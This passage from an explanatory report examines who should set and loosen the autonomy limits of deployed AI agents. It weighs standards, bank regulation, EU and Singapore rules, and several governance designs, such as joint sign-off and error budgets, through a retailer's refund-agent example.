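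The tired supervisor then has the real authority over refunds above $100 but uses very little of it. According to The Next Web, IBM has warned that keeping "humans in the loop" can amount to "liability laundering", because whoever signs takes the blame even when nobody has checked anything.

Amazon's alternative is what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Every agent has its own identity, so the log records that an agent acted on behalf of a particular employee. Whoever deployed the agent remains responsible, even if nobody approved the individual step. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of privileges, and each task has narrower permissions.

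This replaces a tired approver with hard limits, but somebody still has to choose them. Brandwine acknowledges that employees want powerful agents with broad access, while security teams want narrow permissions. If security teams set the limits, an employee answers for an agent whose limits other people chose. Letting employees set them gives the decision to those who benefit from broad access, and the company then depends on their fear of blame to keep them careful.

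### When loosening is justified

People may have good reason to trust an agent more over time. Someone who has watched it work for months knows things about it that nobody could have known when the company wrote the rule. *Implementing Human-in-the-Loop controls for multi-agent AI systems*, which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, wrote for its customers, describes a move from high oversight to "justified autonomy" as a system matures. AWS sells the tools for this, but the idea is reasonable, since a company that never loosened its limits would waste its supervisors' attention on safe cases. Raising the refund cap might even make oversight stricter if a shorter queue led supervisors to read the large refunds again.

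That trust needs strong enough evidence, though. Someone who has completed 750 sessions without a failure can be fairly sure that the agent fails in fewer than 0.4% of sessions. That would justify skipping approvals for many tasks, but not for the login resets, where the break-even rate is 0.2%. The estimate also holds only if the person would have noticed a failure, which becomes less likely once they stop reviewing the agent's steps.

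Judgment also does not improve steadily with familiarity. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes a study of decision-support systems in healthcare in which people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on the systems too much, while novices and experts had better-calibrated trust. A company that loosens an agent's limits as staff become more comfortable with it could therefore be doing so when they are most likely to rely on it too much.

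It also matters whose experience the trust comes from. Developers who let an agent act freely on a personal project usually have to repair the damage themselves, so their growing willingness to skip approvals reflects failures as well as time saved. A supervisor who clears refunds sees the queue get shorter every afternoon, but the fraud reports reach another team weeks later, so the supervisor's trust may reflect only the time saved.

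## What standards, regulators and laws say about owning the risk

Setting an autonomy threshold means accepting a risk on the organization's behalf. Few published rules mention these thresholds, but many specify who may accept such risks. Most of those rules give this authority to the managers who run the activity, and almost none require those managers to bear the losses.

### The risk owner in ISO standards

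The usual definition of a risk owner, someone with both accountability and authority for a risk, comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of ISO's risk vocabulary, keeps that definition and uses a separate term, *interested party* or stakeholder, for anyone who can influence a decision, is affected by it or expects to be. The fraud desk and the customer whose account a thief enters are both interested parties, but that status gives them no authority.

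ISO 31000 (2018), a set of general guidelines on risk management, recommends that top management identify risk owners. It also recommends involving stakeholders early enough for their knowledge to be considered, so stakeholders advise the risk owners, who make the decisions. Auditors can't certify a company against ISO 31000, because it contains recommendations rather than requirements.

The current edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for information security, requires a company to decide which risks it is willing to accept, identify the owner of each risk and plan how to treat it (ISO, 2022). The risk owners must then approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains. The company must also repeat the assessment when someone proposes a significant change. "Risk owner" has the same definition here, since IADC Lexicon also lists it under ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary for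 this family of standards.

ISO/IEC 27001 would cover the login agent because a thief who gets into an account breaches its confidentiality. The risk owner would have to accept the remaining risk of letting the agent reset logins on its own. A mistaken refund may not expose anyone's data, so the standard might not cover the refund cap.

The ISO standard also doesn't specify who the owner should be. The retailer could name the fraud desk, the head of digital service or an executive above both. The standard lists separation of conflicting duties as a control, which might stop sponsors from accepting risks they proposed themselves. But a company may omit any listed control if it justifies doing so.

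Other guidance differs on whether the risk owner should also own the controls. *Risk Ownership and Accountability*, from the technical publisher Packt, recommends assigning each risk and its controls to one senior official with enough authority and experience to choose the response. The Australian Department of Finance's *RMG 211* separates risk owners from control owners, who implement and maintain the controls. The refund cap is a control, so under *RMG 211* its owner might be the team leader who looks after the settings page. That person could regard the increase to $300 in May as routine maintenance.

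### Why the Three Lines Model can favor the sponsor

The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association, published the Three Lines Model in 2020 to replace its "three lines of defense". People in first-line roles deliver products and services and manage the risks involved. People in second-line roles, such as risk management, compliance and IT security, advise the first line, monitor how it manages risk and challenge its decisions. Internal audit is the third line and reports to the governing body, usually the board. The board decides how much risk the organization is willing to take, its *risk appetite*.

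The head of digital service, who sponsors the refund agent, is in the first line, so under the model the person who gets credit for the savings is also responsible for the risk. The second line can object to the refund cap, but first-line managers remain responsible for managing the risk even where the second line reports directly to the board. Calling the sponsor the risk owner would not change the split in the login example, where the sponsor received 80% of the savings and bore 10% of the losses.

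This arrangement is sensible because managers who could pass every risk to a risk department would have little reason to control risks themselves, and the department would end up reviewing its own decisions. The first line also usually knows the daily work best.

A board can still constrain the sponsor, but only if it states its risk appetite precisely. "A low appetite for customer harm" is too vague to set a limit. Suppose instead that the board accepts at most $10,000 a month in mistaken refunds. With a 2% error rate and an average refund of $60, the agent could issue about 8,300 refunds a month within that limit. If a higher refund cap raised the average to $150, the agent could issue only about 3,300.

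In 2013, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines of defense had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that risk and compliance staff, the second line, had lacked the status to challenge the front line, and that much of the system had become box-ticking. The commission was judging an earlier version of the model, but the 2020 version also relies on a second line that can challenge decisions but usually can't make them.

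### Effective challenge at US banks

In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the statistical and financial models that banks use for tasks such as estimating loan losses. It called for *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. The Federal Reserve wrote in the cover letter that this depends on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence". The guidance added that pay should encourage people to challenge models and that control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use.

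On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. Banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old guidance, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

In the new version, challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". Incentives are no longer on that list and come up only later, where the agencies discuss conflicts of interest between reporting lines. The new governance section also omits the statement that control staff should be able to restrict a model, and the agencies now consider the rigor of a validation more important than how a bank organizes its risk function. The 2011 text offered stronger protection. At Boeing, new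 reporting lines did not make reviewers independent while the managers they reviewed could still affect their pay.

Banks also don't have to follow the guidance. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies promise not to criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". If a conventional model scores payments for fraud and an AI agent freezes accounts based on the scores, the guidance covers the model but not the agent.

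The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, acknowledged the gap in *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers would meanwhile have to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

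Regulators have since given bank examiners more material on AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for AI examinations in September 2026. The OCC followed in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title follows a recent executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what US law had called artificial intelligence.

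The OCC suggests limiting an agent's autonomy more tightly when a failure would have more serious consequences, no matter how simple the technology is. It says a basic rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text.

The board and senior management may name accountable executives and an owner for each use, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). People who monitor a running agent should have the "authority and practical ability to intervene". But the OCC framework creates no new requirements for banks. If an examiner asks who approved an agent's limits, the bank can name the executive who sponsored the agent.

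### Personal liability in the United Kingdom

The Parliamentary Commission also found that senior bankers had avoided responsibility for failures by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. On its recommendation, the UK introduced the Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016 and later extended it to most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, provided they can show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

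The UK's senior managers regime has no separate role for AI. The FCA treats AI as part of a firm's technology, and at many larger firms the senior manager for operations is responsible for technology. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what it expects of senior managers when AI harms customers.

One example of the penalties followed a technology failure at the British bank TSB in 2018, when it moved its customers to a new IT platform and many lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its main IT supplier properly. TSB had paid customers £32.7 million in redress, about 400 times the fine.

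The fine would still hurt most people, and few sponsors of AI agents risk anything comparable. But regulators judged the steps Abarca took and did not charge him a share of the loss. That gives a manager in his position a reason to ask suppliers harder questions, and also to keep records showing that somebody asked them. The threat of a fine also doesn't make the manager's share of the losses match their share of the savings, and a manager with good enough records might feel free to loosen an agent's limits.

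The Prudential Regulation Authority's own evaluation of the regime, published in December 2020, was favorable. About 95% of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behavior. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey can't show whether the regime prevented any failures. In July 2025, the Treasury and the regulators proposed simplifying the regime, and the government set a goal of halving its burden on firms. The proposals would cut paperwork such as routine certification but keep a named executive responsible.

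### Rules written for AI

Singapore's framework for agentic AI comes closer to specifying who should set the threshold. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The framework is voluntary, and CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide.

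Companies should limit what an agent can do and make people "meaningfully accountable" by defining when an agent needs human approval, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Singapore's IMDA expects a company's leaders to set the agents' goals and the areas in which they may operate, product teams to design the agents and their controls, and security staff to protect them. Companies should also tell end users which actions an agent may take and what the users are responsible for, and give them a human to contact, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

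At the retailer, leaders would decide that an agent may issue refunds, and the product team would probably choose the $100 cap. The returns team, which pays for wrong refunds, has no special role in this division of responsibilities unless its staff also use the agent. They could report a problem but would have no vote on the cap.

The EU's AI Act is binding but narrower. Article 26 applies to organizations that use AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These organizations must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and must support them. The organizations must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace. The loan software that the bank workers struggled to explain would probably qualify as high-risk if a European bank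 used it, but an ordinary refund agent would not.

The authority to oversee a system under Article 26 doesn't necessarily include authority to choose how much the system does alone. Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can override or stop them. Beyond that, the company is free to organize its oversight as it likes, so a sponsor could set the limit and an overseer could work within it. If Article 26 is breached, the Act makes the company, not the overseer, liable for a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

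None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates.

The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risks. NIST's work on agents in early 2026 dealt mainly with security, identity and authorization, such as how a system can recognize an agent and check what it may access. That work would help a company enforce a threshold, but not decide who should set it.

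NIST's older process for federal information systems is more specific. Only an *authorizing official* can accept a system's security and privacy risks, and that official can also refuse to let it operate. But NIST notes that this official typically oversees the system's budget or runs the operations it supports, so the official could easily be the sponsor.

### Accountability with and without authority

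Supporters of naming one responsible person argue that someone who expects to answer for a failure will take more care, and that when nobody is named, everyone assumes somebody else is checking. Critics reply that companies respond by producing more paperwork, and that the named person becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures they had little control over.

Both sides have evidence, including the record of banks with strong risk officers and the mixed results of laboratory experiments on accountability. But those risk officers had rank, good pay and access to the board as well as a title, so much of a rule's effect depends on what else it gives the person it names.

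| Text | Who answers for the risk | Does the text require authority? | Does that person have to bear the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO vocabulary and ISO/IEC 27001 | The risk owner | Yes, by definition | No |
| Three Lines Model | First-line managers, under the board | They manage the risk, within limits from the board | No |
| US model guidance (2026) | Whoever the bank makes responsible | Challengers need the influence to bring about changes | No |
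| Senior Managers Regime | A named executive | It assumes the executive can take reasonable steps | Only a personal penalty |
| Article 26 of the AI Act | The company | Yes, for the people who oversee the system | The company can face a fine |
| NIST's process for federal systems | The authorizing official | Yes, including the power to refuse | No |

ISO and NIST say most clearly that the same person should have both accountability and authority. By ISO's definition, a supervisor who can reject individual refunds but can't change the cap does not own the refund agent's risk, even if a policy document calls the supervisor its owner. Two-thirds of the technology executives in IBM's survey might not count as risk owners either, since they answered for systems they didn't fully control. An employee about to be named an agent's owner could cite the definition when asking for the power to suspend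 it.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act protects the person overseeing an AI system by requiring the company to give them authority and by leaving any fine with the company. But it doesn't stop the company from dismissing them after a failure.

The sponsor easily passes ISO's test, having both formal accountability for the agent and control over it. Giving one person both protects people from blame for things they can't change, but it doesn't protect the returns team if that person bears only a small part of the damage.

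### A formal say for employees

German law gives some affected employees a say whether or not managers choose to involve them. Staff can elect a works council, and section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives it a right of *co-determination*, which means the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. If the two can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. The Federal Labor Court interprets "designed to monitor" to include any technology capable of monitoring staff, whatever the employer intends.

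The refund agent would probably fall under this rule if it recorded which supervisor approved each refund and how long the decision took. IMDA recommends collecting similar data to find out whether approvers are checking. A German works council could insist that the retailer not use the data to discipline clerks. It might also ask for a daily limit on how many refunds each clerk has to review, which would make the approvals more careful.

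The council's right concerns monitoring, however, and doesn't extend to the agent's error rate or the refund cap. In 2024, the Hamburg Labor Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what staff did in those accounts. An agent that collected no data about employees could likewise fall outside co-determination, even if employees had to spend hours fixing its mistakes.

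Councils also exist only where employees have elected them. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces have one, and these are mostly the larger workplaces. Council members may care more about jobs than about wrong refunds. Customers whom the agent wrongly refuses have no seat on the council, and it has little reason to use its bargaining power for them.

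## Governance structures that give risk-bearers the decision

A company can give the people who pay for an agent's mistakes a say in the agent's limits without a works council or a law. The retailer, whose returns team pays for the refund agent's mistakes, could divide the decision about the agent's $100 cap in at least six ways.

### Six ways to set a refund cap

| Structure | Who proposes a cap | Who approves it | Who can tighten it at once | Who can loosen it | Who pays for wrong refunds |
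|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor decides after consultation | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor | Returns team |
| Team that repairs failures decides | Sponsor or returns team | Returns team | Returns team | Returns team | Returns team |
| Independent risk function holds a veto | Sponsor | Sponsor, unless the risk function objects | Sponsor; the risk function only if its veto covers running agents | Sponsor, unless the risk function objects | Returns team |
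| Sponsor and risk-bearer both sign | Either | Both | Nobody alone, unless the rules make an exception | Both | Returns team, unless they agree to share |
| Committee that includes affected staff | Any member | Committee | Nobody between meetings, unless the chair has emergency powers | Committee | Returns team |
| Sponsor decides but pays for losses | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor's budget, through internal charges |

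Under all six, customers bear the loss when the agent wrongly refuses them.

In the login example, where savings and losses are shared unequally, the sponsor would choose a cap of $1,600 and the returns team about $22, while $200 would be best for the company. If the sponsor only has to consult the returns team, the sponsor can still choose $1,600. If both must sign, the returns team has no reason to accept more than $22 unless the sponsor offers something in return. If a committee votes, the cap will tend towards the preference of its middle member, so whoever appoints the members largely determines the cap.

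### How each structure fails

The sponsor can capture a consultation by choosing whom to ask and what data to show them. The sponsor can also capture a veto if the risk function depends on the sponsor for its budget or its staff's promotions, much as Thiokol depended on NASA.

The returns team is more likely to be too cautious. Suppose 10,000 of the retailer's 20,000 monthly refund requests are for between $22 and $200 and average $60. At a 2% error rate, reviewing one of these costs $4 and prevents an average loss of $1.20, so the $22 cap wastes about $28,000 a month. If another 500 requests average $400, letting the agent handle them alone loses about $2,000 a month after subtracting the saved review costs. On routine errors, the returns team's cap is therefore much more expensive than the sponsor's. But thieves who discovered that the agent pays up to $1,600 without review could take $32,000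 with 20 successful claims of that size.

Committees and double signatures cause delay, which does the most damage when a limit needs tightening. If a vendor's update doubles the error rate to 4% the day after a monthly meeting, the agent will make about 400 extra mistakes before the next meeting. Shared decisions also diffuse responsibility, because each signer may assume the other has checked. The retailer can reduce this problem by having each signature cover something specific. The sponsor could vouch for the measured error rate, and the returns team for its own ability to catch and fix the remaining mistakes.

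Each structure has a different information problem. The returns team may not know that an update has changed the agent. A distant risk function may not understand refunds, and DORA's results on outside approval also suggest this weakness. When the sponsor decides and pays for failures, the returns team still has the best information about them but less reason to collect it, because it no longer bears the cost.

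### Charging the sponsor's budget

Internal charges work best for losses that are frequent and easy to count. For each wrong refund, the sponsor's unit could pay the returns team the amount lost plus a fixed fee for correcting the error. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs its services, describes a related use of internal costs. Google can offer its storage system Bigtable in a fast, highly reliable version and a less reliable one that may cost only 10% to 50% as much. Showing internal teams the difference in cost gives them a reason to choose the cheapest version that meets their needs.

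An insurance-style premium would be better for rare losses, because the sponsor may leave before one happens. If the retailer expects thieves to find a serious flaw about once in ten years and take $200,000, it could charge the unit $20,000 a year, or about eight cents per request, whether or not a theft happens. Someone outside the unit has to estimate that premium, which gives that person part of the decision.

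As with a clawback, the sponsor could avoid the charges by making the agent refuse more customers, so the retailer would also have to find wrongful refusals and charge the sponsor for them.

### Tighten alone, loosen together

A seventh arrangement combines parts of the other six. Any risk-bearer may tighten the agent's limits immediately, but loosening them requires evidence and the signatures of both the sponsor and the returns team. Loosening is harder because a mistake there can lose money that the retailer never recovers, while an unnecessary restriction wastes supervisors' time only until the two sides lift it.

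Several published designs also make it easier to reduce an agent's autonomy than to increase it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, lets any team member reduce an agent's autonomy without formal approval. Increasing it takes at least three, five or eight work cycles, depending on the level, as well as a low error rate and no critical errors. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), software lowers an agent's autonomy on a particular skill when quality falls, but raising it requires evidence of competence and a recorded human authorization. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) uses a score that combines trust, stability and risk. A sudden drop of 0.10 is enough to restrict the agent, but the agent needs three good readings in a row to rise by one level.

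Under this rule, the retailer's agent might only prepare refunds in March, while a supervisor decides each one. The sponsor then proposes a $100 cap on refunds the agent can issue without review. Since a review costs $4, reviewing $100 refunds is worthwhile only if the agent gets more than 4% of them wrong. The returns team rechecks 400 cases without seeing the agent's answers and finds eight mistakes, an error rate of 2% with a 95% upper limit of 3.6%. Because that limit is below 4%, both sides sign.

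In May, a clerk spots five refunds of $95, for orders by different customers, all going to the same new bank card. The clerk stops them before the money leaves and sets the cap to zero for refunds to any card that didn't pay for the order. Unlike Thiokol's engineers, the clerk can do this without first proving the danger. About 50 refunds a day go to such cards, so reviewing them over a weekend costs $400. If a thief could otherwise take $6,000 in that time, the restriction saves more than it costs on average as long as more than one in 15 such alarms is real.

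The sponsor can't lift the restriction alone. The two sides review it within two working days, and if they disagree, the head of operations decides, because the operations budget includes both the savings and the losses. All other refunds continue as before. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a similar rule for agents that repair computer networks, in which an agent is demoted only for the category of incident where it has failed too often.

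In August, the sponsor asks for a $300 cap. Results on small refunds aren't enough to justify it, so the returns team rechecks 600 requests between $100 and $300 and finds six mistakes. That is an error rate of 1%, with an upper limit just under 2%. The upper limit is below the break-even rate for a $200 refund (2%) but above the rate for a $300 refund (1.3%), so the evidence supports a $200 cap. If the error rate stayed at 1%, the sponsor would need about 3,400 cases to justify $300. The two sides should agree on the number of cases beforehand, because a sponsor who checks the results every day can stop when the error rate happens to be low.

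They could also loosen the limit in stages. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests requirements such as minimum observation periods and staged value limits, and recommends starting with small, reversible, closely monitored actions. Because the retailer can cancel store credit, it might let the agent issue up to $200 in credit for a month before allowing payments of that size.

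### ExxonMobil's two steps and the TrustX tiers

Published designs for companies cover how to rate an agent in more detail than whose approval is needed. Zheng and colleagues describe ExxonMobil's process, which begins by rating what the agent can do. That rating sets the highest level of autonomy the agent could have. Reviewers then decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they consider lower levels, down to A1, where people invoke the agent for each task. An application that is too risky even at A1 has to be redesigned.

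ExxonMobil judges whether a risk is acceptable using the risk questionnaires and decision process of its Responsible AI program. The program, which had been running for two years, also includes trained risk advisors. Zheng and colleagues advise other companies to use their own risk assessments, but don't specify whether the sponsor, a risk advisor or the people who repair failures should make the final decision.

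The main example is a deployed ExxonMobil system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. A supervising agent passes each request to specialized agents, which find the gap, read the logs to diagnose it and start a job to fill in the missing data. Each specialist is rated C3, but the system is rated C4 because together they can plan and complete the whole repair. ExxonMobil holds it at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data or introduce errors that nobody notices. A person monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them.

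A second system answers engineers' questions about oil wells, drawing on about 20,000 field reports a year. ExxonMobil lets it only advise (A2), although it could carry out tasks (C3), because installing wrongly sized equipment down a well is hard to undo. The company can later raise or lower either system's permitted level without rating its capability again. Zheng and colleagues consider the two deployments proof that the framework manages risk effectively, but they report no error rates or losses.

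The TrustX framework by Liu and colleagues sorts agents into three tiers. An agent is in Tier 1 only if it scores "low" on all twelve risk dimensions. A single "medium" score puts it in Tier 2, and a single "high" score or full autonomy puts it in Tier 3. Tier 1 calls for basic documentation and logs. Tier 2 adds controls such as a kill switch. Tier 3 adds outside validation and continuous monitoring, and may need the board's approval.

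The refund agent could fall into either of the upper tiers. Liu and colleagues put a typical transaction agent in Tier 2, with a "low" score for its authority to act. But in their scoring guide, "low" is for agents that only read or advise, and "high" is for those with full authority to execute transactions. They also put customer service agents that resolve tickets independently in Tier 3. A sponsor filling in the form could copy the lower scores and avoid going to the board. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective. Their scores are illustrations for typical agents, and they give no data on whether the tiers predict harm.

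### Named owners for the gaps between teams

Iyer proposes a named owner, with the power to contain a failure, for each part of an agent system that might otherwise belong to nobody.

| What needs an owner | Owner | What should alert the owner | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool's agreed behavior | A contract owner for that tool | The tool does something outside the agreement | Disable the tool or return to a fixed version |
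| The chain of actions an agent takes | The owner of the agent or workflow | An action outside the agreed scope | Stop the run and quarantine the workflow |
| The point where one team's AI output enters another team's system | An owner whom both teams name | Outputs vary unusually | Coordinate a rollback and correct both teams' records |
| The model version | The model owner | Declining quality or changed behavior | Restore an earlier version after checking the effects on others |
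| Unannounced changes | A change owner | A detector for changes to models, prompts or tools | Freeze the agent |

The jointly named owner comes closest to giving risk-bearers a say. If the refund agent wrongly flags 50 customers as fraudsters and the accounts department blocks them, restoring an earlier version of the agent won't unblock them, so somebody needs authority over both the agent and the account system.

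Iyer scored imagined failures and also showed the categories to three engineering managers, who recognized nearly all of them. Two of the three wanted the fix Iyer recommends for the boundary between teams but didn't expect it to happen. No data are available comparing a company's results before and after adopting the scheme.

### Google's error budgets

Google has long had its developers and reliability engineers agree on a limit beforehand, though for software releases rather than agents. It judges developers largely on speed and reliability engineers on stability. Google observes that without an agreed measure, the balance between speed and stability may depend on who negotiates better.

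Under an *error budget*, product managers set a reliability target, and a monitoring system measures whether the service meets it. The difference between the target and perfect reliability is the budget. Developers may release new software as long as some of the budget remains.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) covers a game service that aims to complete 99.9% of requests successfully. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, up to 1,000 may fail. If more fail, the team halts all releases except urgent fixes and security updates until the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget, or 200 failures, requires a postmortem. Disputes about the calculation go to the chief technology officer.

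A budget can run out quickly. In an example from Google Cloud, one hour in which half of all requests fail uses about 70% of a month's budget at the same target. A strict policy could then block releases for weeks. Google Cloud (2018) concedes that a month-long freeze may be unacceptable and recommends at least slowing releases drastically.

Telukunta and colleagues extend the idea to agents by counting bad decisions and reducing the agent's autonomy as the budget runs down. Suppose the retailer accepts 500 mistakes in 20,000 refund decisions a month, a 97.5% accuracy target. At a 2% error rate, the agent makes 400 mistakes and stays within the budget. If an update raises the rate to 3%, the agent makes 20 a day and uses up the budget on day 25. The software then automatically sends every refund to a supervisor.

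Google's system registers a failed request automatically, but a wrong refund looks like any other payment until someone checks it. The retailer would have to estimate the error rate from a sample, and a small audit could easily miss a rise from 2% to 3%. In 500 audited cases, an agent with a 2% error rate would usually show between 4 and 17 mistakes, and one with a 3% rate between 8 and 23.

Error budgets also leave open who has authority. Google notes that they work only if reliability engineers have the power to stop a launch, but it lets teams loosen the target when they are struggling to release new features. At the retailer, loosening the target would loosen the agent's limits, so it should require both signatures.

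Evidence on the results is thin. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) reports a survey of 572 professionals, 46% of whom used such reliability targets, called service level objectives (SLOs). Of these, 90% took some action after missing a target, but more than half rarely or never reviewed their targets. The survey, a collaboration with Google, didn't test whether the targets reduced failures. In Google's *SLO Engineering Case Studies*, an engineer at the note-taking company Evernote reports better relations between developers and operations staff, and says the target once helped them cut five disruptive release windows to two. This account is self-reported and has no comparison group.

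### When risk-bearers block useful automation

This objection is serious, since the returns team's cap would waste $28,000 a month. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) counts under-delegation as a failure alongside over-delegation, such as having an expensive engineer do repetitive work that an agent could do safely. The consultancy Bain argues that companies move faster when legal, risk and compliance staff help solve problems instead of acting as vetoes, and recommends placing a risk specialist in each priority team.

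Bain offers no figures for this advice, and deploying agents faster doesn't necessarily mean deploying them better. A specialist inside the team would know the agent well but might depend on the team's manager for promotion, as Boeing's reviewers did. Bain also says that demonstrated performance, rather than business pressure or deadlines, should decide whether an agent gets more autonomy, and requiring a risk-bearer's signature can help enforce that.

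To keep the returns team from refusing every request, the retailer can require it to state what evidence would change its mind. If the team doesn't answer within ten working days, the request goes to the head of operations. The retailer could also credit the team with part of the savings, so it has something to lose by refusing. With these conditions, a refusal delays a useful change but rarely stops it permanently.

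### Small firms and fast agents

Small companies often have no separate risk function. In McCoy and Forsgren's survey, 32% of respondents in organizations with up to 100 employees had a reliability team, compared with 64% in those with more than 10,000. But TechBeacon's *SRE in practice* says error budgets can work without such a team if developers and the product owner follow the rules.

In a five-person shop, the owner already both receives the savings from an agent and pays for the losses. The owner may still misjudge the danger, as the founder of PocketOS did, and may overlook losses to customers. Whoever answers customers' emails could be allowed to switch the agent off, and the shop could set a daily limit on total refunds through its payment provider. Neither safeguard requires a committee, though an employee may hesitate to overrule the owner.

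Speed is a problem for any structure that relies on people to approve individual actions. In *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI*, Subbarayalu recommends that a named person approve payments before an agent makes them. Approving all 20,000 refund requests this way would cost the retailer $80,000 a month. It might also achieve little, because reviewers' attention fades. In Subbarayalu's example, reviewers' average time per case falls from four minutes to 22 seconds within six months.

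An agent that pays 200 refunds an hour, each up to $100, could lose $20,000 in the hour it might take a committee to meet. The committee can decide beforehand what should stop the agent, such as more than $5,000 in refunds in an hour or three to the same card, and let software apply the rule. People can then take their time deciding whether to restart the agent. Bain also wants the platform to enforce such limits, and warns that a company can't rely on a kill switch it has never tested.

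Supervisors still need enough capacity for the cases the software sends them. Telukunta and colleagues would block a deployment if peak demand for oversight exceeded what people could handle with their tools. If the agent escalates 60 refunds an hour and the supervisors can properly read only 45, the retailer has to hire someone, filter the cases better or slow the agent down.

### People outside the company

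None of the six structures includes customers. The retailer could appoint a representative for them, perhaps from customer support, who reads a sample of refusals each week and can tighten the agent's limits as the returns team can. Support staff hear the complaints and know which refusals seem unfair, but the retailer pays them and customers can't replace them. An outside consumer group would be more independent, but it would know less about the agent and probably couldn't respond the same day.

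Companies can also bring customers' experience into their reliability targets. Evernote chose its 99.95% uptime target after talking to its support and product teams and, above all, listening to users. It counted planned maintenance as downtime because it couldn't assume that users had seen the announcements. Consulting users seems uncommon. In McCoy and Forsgren's survey, only 28% of respondents with reliability targets worked with users to develop them.

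Contracts give customers more power if they can negotiate. Google describes promising business customers 99.9% availability, with penalties if it falls short, and setting itself a stricter internal target to avoid those penalties. Someone who buys one lamp can't negotiate such terms, but the retailer could still promise all its customers that a person will review any refusal within two days if they ask. It should also honor what its agent tells them. Subbarayalu describes an insurer's AI agent that confirmed in writing a benefit the customer's policy didn't include. Nobody noticed the error for three weeks.

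Compensation makes the retailer bear part of the customer's loss, but only when the customer complains. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a customer $80 and one in four such customers complains. Repaying $80 to those who complain costs the retailer an average of $20 per mistake, so its incentive to prevent mistakes is only a quarter of what it should be. Paying $320 per complaint would correct this but would also attract false claims. A better method is to audit refusals at random, then find and repay everyone affected by the same errors, including people who never complained.

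For ordinary refunds, compensation backed by audits is probably the most useful of the three, since it requires neither bargaining power nor a representative who wins arguments. It works less well when money can't repair the harm, such as when the agent sends a customer's new address to a violent former partner. The retailer should ban the agent from disclosing addresses and lift that ban only if the customers' representative agrees.
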